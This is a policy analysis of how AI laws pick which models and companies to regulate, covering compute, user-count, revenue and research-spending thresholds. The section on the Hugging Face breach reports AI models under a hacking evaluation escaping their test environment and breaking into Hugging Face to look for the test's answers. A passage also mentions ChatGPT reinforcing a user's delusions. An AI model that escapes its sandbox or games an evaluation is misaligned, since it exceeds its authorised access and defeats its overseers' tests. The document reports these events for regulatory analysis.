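Penalties give developers some reason to be honest, because if a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The Illinois audits will help less with this problem. As Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, they apply to large frontier developers, so a company that understates its compute and stays outside the definition never has to hire an auditor. California has recognised the problem and requires its Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether people other than the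 developer could verify who is covered.

The most practical independent check is probably cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as possible now, but each cloud company sees only its own customers, and there are no such records for a developer that uses its own data centre. The H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them, so they are weak evidence if the developer is dishonest. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

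## Whether training compute tracks danger

Even an accurate total for training compute helps a regulator only if models above a threshold tend to be more dangerous than models below it. Premise 3, that officials can measure some quantity that tracks the harm, therefore depends on how well training compute predicts danger.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) concede in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder guide to risk. They defend it only as the best available measure for identifying, early and cheaply, the models that officials should examine.

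Researchers have found scaling laws in which more training compute goes with lower loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. People are also likely to use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures matter more.

The first step, from compute to loss, is the most regular. A typical scaling law has the form L = E + k × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C the compute, and E the error that no amount of compute removes. If b is 0.05, for illustration, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the remaining error. Particular skills improve much less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute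 reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores rose sharply. The Institute treats such surprises as a reason to look closely at the largest models. They also mean that a tenfold increase in compute may greatly affect a particular danger or not affect it at all.

The other advantages are practical. Unlike test results or user numbers, an estimate of compute is available before training starts. Compute is also roughly proportional to cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. According to both works, outsiders can also verify the total, but this is more a possibility than a present advantage because the checks described in the last section are weak.

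Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) adds that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, and only the largest companies could easily pay for them, which would hurt startups. This is the best answer to the earlier question of why a government should not simply inspect every model.

All three sources propose using compute only to trigger scrutiny. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results determine which safeguards the developer needs. To refute these proposals, a critic therefore has to show not just that compute is an imperfect proxy, but that the threshold misses models that warrant scrutiny or catches so many harmless ones that it no longer saves much work.

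### Getting more from a smaller training run

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker, and so less dangerous, model. That is true while the training method stays the same, but methods keep improving. The Institute for Law and AI cites research estimating that, every nine months, better algorithms improve models as much as doubling the compute would.

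If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it falls tenfold in about 30 months. The American order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023. By December 2026, 38 months later, a developer could match what 10²⁶ operations would have produced then with about 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold. The real figure could be quite different, since the nine-month estimate comes from past models and progress varies between abilities.

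Heim and Koessler reply that these improvements are gradual and not an active attempt to get round the rules. That matters for judging the developer's conduct, but it does not make the model any less dangerous.

Training after the main run creates a similar problem. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as up to 5 to 20 times the training compute. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 1% for fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning brings gains in that range, the model could perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. European and Californian law both count fine-tuning compute,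 but here that raises the total only to 9.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the European threshold.

Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, and inference has also grown in importance. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. This is a stronger objection to Heim and Koessler's recommendation than to the laws, which include at least some reinforcement learning in the compute total.

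Developers can also derive a small model from a large one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that four methods let developers reach high capability without a large training run: distillation, quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), pruning (removing some of them) and sparse upcycling (turning a trained dense model into a mixture of experts).

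The last three are weaker examples than distillation, at least in Europe. They start from the large model's own weights, and the European Commission treats a provider's later changes as development of the same model, so the original compute should still count. A distilled model has new weights, and the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train its teacher. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but according to the Center, legislators dropped that provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording.

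### Inference as a gap

Unlike the methods above, extra computation at the time of use adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference, by having the model reason for longer or try many times.

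*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. The hundredfold saving is only illustrative, but repeated attempts could help a model make up for less training. If a model with 100 billion parameters has a 1% chance of finding a way into a particular server on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. At 20,000 tokens each, those attempts would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. The 15-trillion-token training run in the last section used 4.5 million times as much.

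Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the successful one. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, so repeated attempts probably help most with cyberattacks. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to test each set of instructions in a laboratory, and 500 sets would not help much if 499 of them were wrong.

The software around a model also affects what it can do. *Beyond Training* describes "agentic scaffolding", which lets a model use tools, keep a memory and work in a loop. A company could give a model it released a year ago new abilities by improving its scaffolding, without further training.

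Inference's contribution to recent progress is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers increased inference compute and relied more on reinforcement learning over the same few months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. It uses a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

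Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the claim in its title. One check suggested in the discussion of the post is whether inference costs are doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete. If they aren't, models are not completing longer tasks simply because developers use ever more computation. But even an affordable amount of inference can make a model more capable, and no current threshold counts it.

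Adding all inference to the total would not fix this. Five hundred people who each ask a model for a recipe might use the same compute as one hacker who makes 500 attempts to break into a server. A model's total inference mostly reflects its popularity, whereas its ability depends on how much inference it can apply to one problem. A regulator would therefore need to know the compute used per task. *Beyond Training* points out that inference consists of many small requests, often generated by software, which makes it much harder to oversee than a few long training runs.

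### Frontier models below 10²⁶

The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk predates most of this evidence. In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was unstable and that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed the existing rules and overlooked the limited role thresholds could play. Also in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, writing that its focus on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts.

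Legislators kept the thresholds anyway. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, the bill's drafters excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. The exclusion was a political compromise and did not reflect a finding that smaller models were safe.

Defenders of training compute as a measure of danger could accept much of what Hooker predicted. If small models match large ones only later, the first model to acquire a dangerous ability will still be a large one, and officials will examine it. The Institute for Law and AI argues that society may then be able to prepare defences before the ability spreads. For a leaked weapon recipe, where the first copy does most of the harm, catching the first capable model would achieve most of what a regulator wants. But the argument depends on the most capable models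 also being the ones trained with the most compute. Transformer wrote in 2024 that this had consistently been true of language models.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This weakens the case for compute thresholds more than the evidence on efficiency or distillation does, because it concerns leading developers rather than those catching up. California requires a report at release only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company could release one of the world's most capable models without having to file one.

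Outsiders cannot easily check McCandlish's statement, and Anthropic is campaigning for a federal safety law. Still, a company has little to gain from falsely claiming that existing laws miss its best models. The statement covers only one developer, and others may use more compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) associates leading frontier models with about 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure could be right for some laboratories but not Anthropic, in which case models of similar ability differ more than tenfold in compute, and a threshold of 10²⁶ covers some and misses others.

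### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known incident of 2026 reportedly happened for reasons other than a failure of the compute threshold, although it looks like another such failure. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

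SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which is based on harm. KQED explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A model trained with 10²⁸ operations could have done the same thing without triggering a report, so lowering the compute threshold would not have been enough to require one.

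California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends broader incident reporting, which addresses the problem more directly. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. If that includes companies of every size, compute would no longer determine who must meet those standards, and startups could face the testing costs that Transformer warned about.

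The breach also supports one of Heim and Koessler's points. At least one of the models involved was unreleased, so a rule based on public users or sales would have missed it, but OpenAI already knew its training compute.

### A federal threshold of 10²⁵

A draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as the state laws do. A lower threshold of 10²⁵ came under debate after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, citing dangers including biological attacks and the loss of human control. McCandlish's disclosure is a strong argument for the lower figure. A federal threshold of 10²⁶ would leave the same gap as the state laws, whereas 10²⁵ would also cover frontier models trained with as little as a tenth of that compute.

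On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden startups and independent developers whose models are far from the frontier. Large laboratories could more easily afford to comply, so the rule might protect them from competition. EconoTimes reports the argument but gives no estimate of how many small companies the threshold would cover.

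The developer in the last section, with 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, needs about seven million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $14 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. A well-funded startup can afford that, but few independent developers can. The European threshold is already 10²⁵, and Epoch's June 2025 count of publicly disclosed models at or above it included only 12 developers. Sacks's warning is therefore plausible for some startups but seems overstated for people working alone. It will become more plausible for startups as computation gets cheaper.

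The exception is someone who modifies another company's large model. Suppose an independent developer spends $5,000 fine-tuning an open model that originally took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A federal threshold of 10²⁵ would cover many such hobbyists if the law counted the original training against them, but almost none if it counted only their own computation or used something like Europe's one-third rule. For these developers, how the law counts computation matters far more than whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A revenue test could also spare small companies, as the next section explains.

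### Wrongly caught and wrongly missed

*Frontier AI Auditing* divides threshold errors into false positives, where a company faces more scrutiny than its risk justifies, and false negatives, where a dangerous system gets too little. The evidence on compute includes both kinds.

| Evidence | Error | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Older models above 10²⁵ that smaller ones have overtaken | Wrongly caught | Follows from better algorithms; Europe lets developers dispute their status |
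| Growing numbers above 10²⁶: Epoch projects about 30 notable models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030 | Wrongly caught, if most are harmless | Counts models, not dangers |
| Frontier Claude models below 10²⁶ | Wrongly missed by the American laws | One company's statement |
| Distilled models | Wrongly missed | Clear mechanism, but no count of dangerous cases |
| Abilities gained through inference | Wrongly missed | Most convincing where success is easy to check |
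| Hugging Face breach | Neither | The law's definition of an incident excluded it |

A fixed compute threshold can include harmless models and miss capable ones, and both errors can grow at once. As algorithms improve, more harmless models exceed the threshold because computation is cheap, and a growing number of capable models fall below it because they need less computation. Raising the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second, while lowering it does the reverse. Only a better metric, or a second test after the first, can reduce both.

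At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, wrongly excluding models currently looks like a more serious error than covering harmless ones, because the excluded models include some of the most capable in the world and a single catastrophe could do far more harm than unnecessary paperwork at many companies. Which error is worse is much less clear at 10²⁵, because nobody has shown how many models just above that threshold are dangerous.

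To test directly whether training compute tracks danger, evaluators would group models by compute, for example 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and above 10²⁶. They would then give a random sample from each group the same tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. They would have to allow tools, fine-tuning and as much inference as a determined attacker could buy. Otherwise, the tests would miss abilities that the compute total also fails to reflect.

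Current laws will not produce this comparison by themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. But a law that requires reports only on models above its threshold provides little evidence about those below it, so officials could receive reassuring reports while the dangerous models went unreported. To make the comparison, they would need to test smaller models and obtain compute figures from the developers.

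Suppose 200 models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and ten of them are dangerous. A random sample of 60 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten, so testing would not need to cover every model. If full safety duties cost $1 million per model, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cost $200 million, or $20 million for each dangerous model covered. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the lower threshold would be worthwhile if the duties cut the chance of a catastrophe by more than two percentage points for each dangerous model.

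A cheap first test would lower the cost considerably. If crossing 10²⁵ triggered only a $50,000 test, and only the ten models that failed it faced the full duties, the total would be $20 million, or $2 million for each dangerous model. The duties would then need to cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points to justify that cost. If the test were reliable, such a rule would answer much of Sacks's objection. The rule is also close to what Heim and Koessler meant by a filter.

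Comparing the groups would also show whether compute should be the first stage. If dangerous models were rare below 10²⁵, more common from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and most common above that, compute would be useful for screening, and the dispute would be about where to set the threshold. If they were about equally common in all three groups, no compute threshold would help identify them.

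## Thresholds based on users and company size

For regulators who distrust training compute as a measure, two common alternatives are the number of people who use a service and the amount of money a company earns or spends. Regulators can use the number of users to estimate how many people a failure could reach. Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford to comply.

### Forty-five million users

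The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that host or find other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It imposes basic duties on all of them and many additional duties on those that average at least 45 million monthly users in the Union (about a tenth of its population) over six months. The additional duties begin four months after the European Commission designates a service as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine".

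The EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) lists the duties of a designated company. It must assess the risks its service poses to society, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. It must also publish an archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to some of its data, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover. Reaching the threshold triggers these duties, but the service may keep growing.

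The companies count their own users, using different methods. On the European Commission's list of designated services, LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. Because one person can make many visits, these figures don't show how many people use LinkedIn. The Act allows the Commission to adopt detailed counting rules, but *Zalando v Commission* (2025), by the law firm A&L Goodbody, explains that it has not done so and that companies' figures may not be comparable.

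### How ChatGPT became a search engine

OpenAI publishes a count of European users for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

| Six months to | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first figure was just under the threshold, but a six-month average lags behind the current user count of a service that is growing quickly. Search Engine Land gives an average of 11.2 million for the previous six months. If ChatGPT search grew at a constant rate across the two periods, about five million users a month, it already had roughly 54 million in March 2025. Averaging prevents one unusual month from triggering designation, but it causes some delay.

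A much longer delay followed. The 120.4 million figure was public by October 2025, and *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the service when OpenAI published the next figure in April. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The difficulty was deciding whether a chatbot is a search engine, since nobody disputed that ChatGPT had enough users.

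The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. ChatGPT usually gives a written answer instead of a list of links, but the words "any format" seem to cover that. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) adds that the preamble to the AI Act expressly anticipates chatbots that search the web and combine the results into one answer. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission reached a similar conclusion, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web".

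OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, 15 months after the end of the first period in which its average exceeded the threshold of 45 million users. The latest count, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is more than four times that threshold.

The law firm Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI must assess risks once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A social network might rarely launch such a feature, but a chatbot's abilities can change with every new model. The advertising archive also matters immediately, because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August.

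### When the model decides to search

Under the DSA, a person is an "active recipient" of a search engine if they submit a query and see information that the service has indexed and presented. This is simple to apply to Google, where everyone who types a query wants a search. But ChatGPT can search the web without being asked to, so someone who asks it for a pasta recipe may become an active recipient without knowing it.

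OpenAI counts only users of its "online search features". Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because every user has the search feature and the model controls when it runs. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the 159.1 million search users as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's European users.

The two methods should give similar results for frequent users, because one search in a month is enough for a person to be counted. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of prompts that lead to a search. If each prompt independently had that chance, someone who sent three prompts in a month would have an 84% chance of being counted, and someone who sent ten would have a 99.8% chance. But real prompts are not independent, and a person who uses ChatGPT only to correct their grammar may never trigger a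 search.

OpenAI's method gives a developer some control over its total. Suppose 100 million people each send a chatbot three prompts a month. If the chatbot runs a search for 46% of prompts, about 84 million of those people count. If the developer adjusts the model to run a search for only 10% of prompts, the count falls to 27 million, below the threshold, although the same people are asking the same questions.

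Counting every user would prevent this, but it would include people who saw nothing from the web. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that a model serves much the same function as a search index when it produces facts from its training. That comparison seems weak, because a search index records which page each piece of information came from and a model's weights generally don't. ChatGPT has far more than 45 million users by either method, so the dispute matters more for smaller chatbots.

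For OpenAI, the scope of the duties matters more than the number of users. Lorente and Gardhouse mention a New York Times investigation into a vulnerable user whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, which can happen in a conversation without any search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the designation leaves this open. A narrow reading would exclude conversations, which are how most people use ChatGPT.

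Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, because paying users can build customised versions and share them publicly. The Commission designated it only as a search engine, and OpenAI has not published how many people use the customised versions.

### Zalando's visitors

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had already disputed how to count the users of a mixed service. It sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, but only the hosting makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of its more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of sales.

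The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that people count as users if they saw other sellers' information, whether or not they bought anything. Someone who buys Zalando's own shoes may have looked at a dozen pairs from other sellers first. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, both used the same page. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission was entitled to count all of them.

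According to A&L Goodbody, a company may still count only the people exposed to other sellers' content if it has a reliable way to do so, but its method must not underestimate the total. The company therefore bears the consequences of its own poor records, which seems right because nobody else can improve them. The rule also favors OpenAI over Zalando, since a chatbot's developer can log every search.

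Zalando now reports two figures, which the European Commission lists as 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. If the second figure is reliable, the platform is well below the threshold, but the Commission has not ended the designation. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It argues that the lower court's broad view of third-party content could bring supermarkets and media companies under the Act (Retail Gazette, *Zalando escalates DSA dispute to EU Court of Justice*, 2025).

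### Amazon and the safer shop

Amazon did not dispute its user count, now 181.3 million, but argued that the count does not show danger. It said marketplaces cannot cause "systemic" risk because they are not interconnected as banks are. It also claimed that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces because large ones have a reputation to protect, which would mean the law puts its heaviest duties on the safer marketplaces.

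The EU General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It interpreted "systemic" as referring to effects on society as a whole, so a single marketplace can create a systemic risk if enough people use it. Even a large marketplace with a good record might expose many people to illegal goods in the future.

A hypothetical example partly supports the court. Suppose 2% of a small marketplace's one million users see a dangerous product each month, compared with 0.1% of Amazon's 181.3 million. The small marketplace's users are 20 times as likely to see one, but Amazon exposes about 181,000 people and the small marketplace exposes 20,000. However, 20 such marketplaces would together expose 400,000 people, more than twice as many as Amazon, and none would have the extra duties.

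The court asked only whether the legislators' choice was "manifestly inappropriate", a test that leaves them a lot of room, so the judgment doesn't establish that user numbers are a good measure of risk. It accepted the Commission's argument for relying on one number, that judging each platform's effect on society and the economy would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. Amazon had proposed a presumption instead, like the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital companies. The example of ChatGPT suggests that a numerical threshold saves less time than the court supposed, because someone still has to decide what kind of service has reached it.

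Amazon also objected that a platform could dominate one country and stay below the threshold of 45 million users. A network used by every adult in Portugal would have fewer than ten million users, but it could influence a Portuguese election. The court replied that the threshold concerns risks to the Union as a whole, and that the Union has a democratic process too. This explains why the threshold is so high, but Portugal would still have to rely on the Act's basic duties or national law for protection.

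Amazon said in a statement that the EU tech label was meant for companies that are funded mainly by advertising and distribute speech, according to The Star's *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025). The Austrian Parliament's *Cases brought before the Court of Justice* (2026) lists two appeals against the court's judgment.

### User thresholds elsewhere

Other governments have chosen very different numbers.

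| Rule | Number of users | Other conditions | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million a month | Online platform or search engine | Risk assessment, audits, data access |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1 | More than 34 million a month, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share posts | Recommends content to users | Extra duties, including optional identity checks for adults |
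| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million a month | Generative AI system available to the public in California | Free detection tool, marking of generated images, video and audio |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | 1 million registered, or 100,000 a month | Imitates human personality and interaction | Security assessment |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Average of 1 million a day | Foreign AI company; revenue tests are alternatives | Appointment of a local representative |

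Britain's threshold of 34 million users is about half the country's population, while China's threshold of 100,000 is less than 0.01% of its population. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of service covered, listed in the third column. A government can set a lower threshold for a narrower, riskier kind of service without covering thousands of harmless websites.

Britain assigns services to Category 1 based on their reach and whether they have features that help content spread. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, challenged the regulations that set these criteria. It feared that Wikipedia would qualify, partly because tools that direct editors to certain pages might count as recommending content. Category 1 services must give adults the option to verify their identity and to filter out unverified users. Wikimedia argued that this could endanger volunteers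 who edit anonymously, or allow vandals to block corrections from unverified editors. Wikipedia might have to cut its British audience by about three quarters to stay out of the category.

The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025. But the judge said the decision did not permit rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations, and that the government might have to amend the regulations if they did. Wikimedia's warning illustrates a drawback of counting users, which is that a useful service could turn readers away to stay under a threshold without making anyone safer.

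### A companion chatbot and an encyclopedia

Suppose a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, has 200,000 monthly users and seriously harms 1% of them, or 2,000 people, in a year, perhaps by encouraging them to stop taking medication. Suppose also that an online encyclopedia has 150 million monthly users and seriously harms one in ten million, or 15 people, in the same year. The DSA's threshold would cover the encyclopedia but not the chatbot.

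User counts also don't measure how much time people spend with a service. If the chatbot's users each talk to it for two hours a day, together they spend 12 million hours a month with it. If the encyclopedia's readers each spend five minutes a month on it, together they spend 12.5 million. By this measure the two services are almost the same size, although the encyclopedia has 750 times as many users.

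The number of users a service has doesn't show how safe it is. Wikipedia has 151.1 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission lists no action against it since its designation in April 2023. AliExpress has 104.3 million and received a €550 million fine in July 2026. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site that had fallen below the threshold, on 27 May 2025 and opened proceedings against it the same day.

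Regulators still have a reason to watch the encyclopedia, because if it published the wrong date for an election, the mistake could reach more people in a day than the chatbot does in a year. But compliance could be expensive. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million to €260 million a year. Even a tenth of the lower figure would be a heavy burden for a charity, so a light duty such as a short risk assessment seems more reasonable than the full set of obligations.

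Lowering the threshold for every service to 100,000 users would catch the chatbot, but also many recipe sites and hobby forums. China's draft avoids this by applying its threshold only to AI that imitates human interaction. User numbers are a better guide to total harm within that category because the services are more alike. But a companion chatbot with 50,000 users would fall below even China's monthly figure, and at the same rate it could harm 500 people. A rule with no threshold is better for harms like these. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators of any size to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

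User counts work least well for companies that supply models to others. If 100 apps with a million users each run on the same model, 100 million people depend on it, but no app comes near the 45 million threshold. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it. Legislators who want to regulate the developer therefore often base thresholds on its finances.

### Half a billion dollars

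California's SB 53 classifies a developer that passes the compute threshold as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Affiliates are linked by control, as under Rule 144, so the total includes the revenue of companies that share a controlling owner with the developer.

Including affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. A laboratory that earns $20 million counts as large if a retailer with $10 billion in revenue controls it, but as small if the retailer has only a minority stake without control, however much it has invested. SB 53 doesn't specify what percentage of ownership gives control, whereas the rule on large traders presumes control at 25%.

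New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, and Illinois's law follows the same template. The version that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. South Korea requires foreign companies to have a local representative if they have a million daily users, total revenue of one trillion won, or AI revenue of ten billion won.

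The revenue test protects small companies more when the compute threshold it accompanies is lower. At the rental price used in the last section, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, which few small companies can afford. Some start-ups can afford a run of 10²⁵, so if Congress adopted that threshold, a revenue test would address much of David Sacks's objection.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing does not count as a large developer under SB 53, even if it has trained the most capable model in the world. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become large until January 2028.

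### Regulating the company by its research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They would identify those developers by their spending on AI research and development.

Company-wide thresholds are appealing partly because many precautions apply to a whole company rather than to one model. A developer has one security team protecting all its models from theft, and its staff may use several unreleased models at once. A company-wide total also avoids many disputes over how to count compute. Nobody has to decide whether a failed experiment or a "teacher" model belongs to a particular training run, because the company paid for all of it.

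The proposal looks stronger now than it did in 2025. If Anthropic trained frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as its co-founder said, a compute threshold can exclude a leading developer that a spending test would cover. The table applies three tests to four invented companies: a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue above $500 million, and AI research spending above $1 billion a year.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | Tests met |
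|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient frontier laboratory | 8 × 10²⁵ | $5 billion | $4 billion | Revenue, spending |
| Laboratory with nothing to sell yet | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $2 billion | Compute, spending |
| Retailer with one large model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | $400 million | Compute, revenue |
| Carmaker developing self-driving cars | 10²⁴ | $100 billion | $3 billion | Revenue, spending |

SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so only the retailer has them. The spending test covers both laboratories, which are probably the companies a legislator has in mind. However, it also covers the carmaker, whose software is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, and leaves out the retailer.

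The carmaker illustrates the main objection, that a company's size is a worse indicator of its models' danger than compute is. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, agreed with California's expert group that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were better at the time than developer-level ones. They wrote that the distinctive challenges of the most advanced models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)". They also considered compute clear and hard to evade, since most developers are far enough above or below a threshold to know which side they are on.

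These comments came before the disclosure about Anthropic's models, which weakens the claim that compute tracks risk better. The point about clarity remains strong, because developers can account for research spending in different ways. If a developer buys $3 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it could report $3 billion this year or $600 million a year for five years, and only the first figure exceeds $1 billion. It would also have to decide whether an engineer who improves its advertising software is doing AI research.

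A statute could settle such questions with fixed definitions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a threshold if they are allowed to leave out discarded work or count only the final model's end-to-end training. It recommends stricter accounting for both cost and compute. A spending threshold needs these rules at least as much as a compute threshold does, although tax authorities and auditors have long experience checking what companies spend.

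### Combining the tests

Legislators disagree on whether to regulate models, companies or both. CSIS found that frontier AI laws and commitments largely call for similar safety practices, such as risk assessment and security, but differ in what they govern.

A law's coverage depends on how it combines its tests as well as on which tests it uses. If a company must meet two thresholds to be covered, as for SB 53's full duties, the law exempts more harmless companies, but also every dangerous one that falls below either threshold. If meeting one is enough, the law covers more dangerous companies, but also more harmless ones. In the table, a rule that covered any company above the compute *or* the spending threshold would include the two laboratories and the retailer, and only the carmaker's status would be in doubt.

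The EU's AI Act contains a loose version of a user threshold. The Commission can consider how many people use a model when deciding whether to designate one below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This test counts businesses rather than their customers, which helps with suppliers whose models reach the public through other companies' apps.

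Weil and colleagues favour compute as the first filter and tests of a model's abilities as the second. They would use company size mainly to exempt small businesses or give them only some of the duties. A start-up might have to report its models but not run the expensive evaluations required of a large developer. Each measure is reasonably well suited to its use, since revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to what its model can do.

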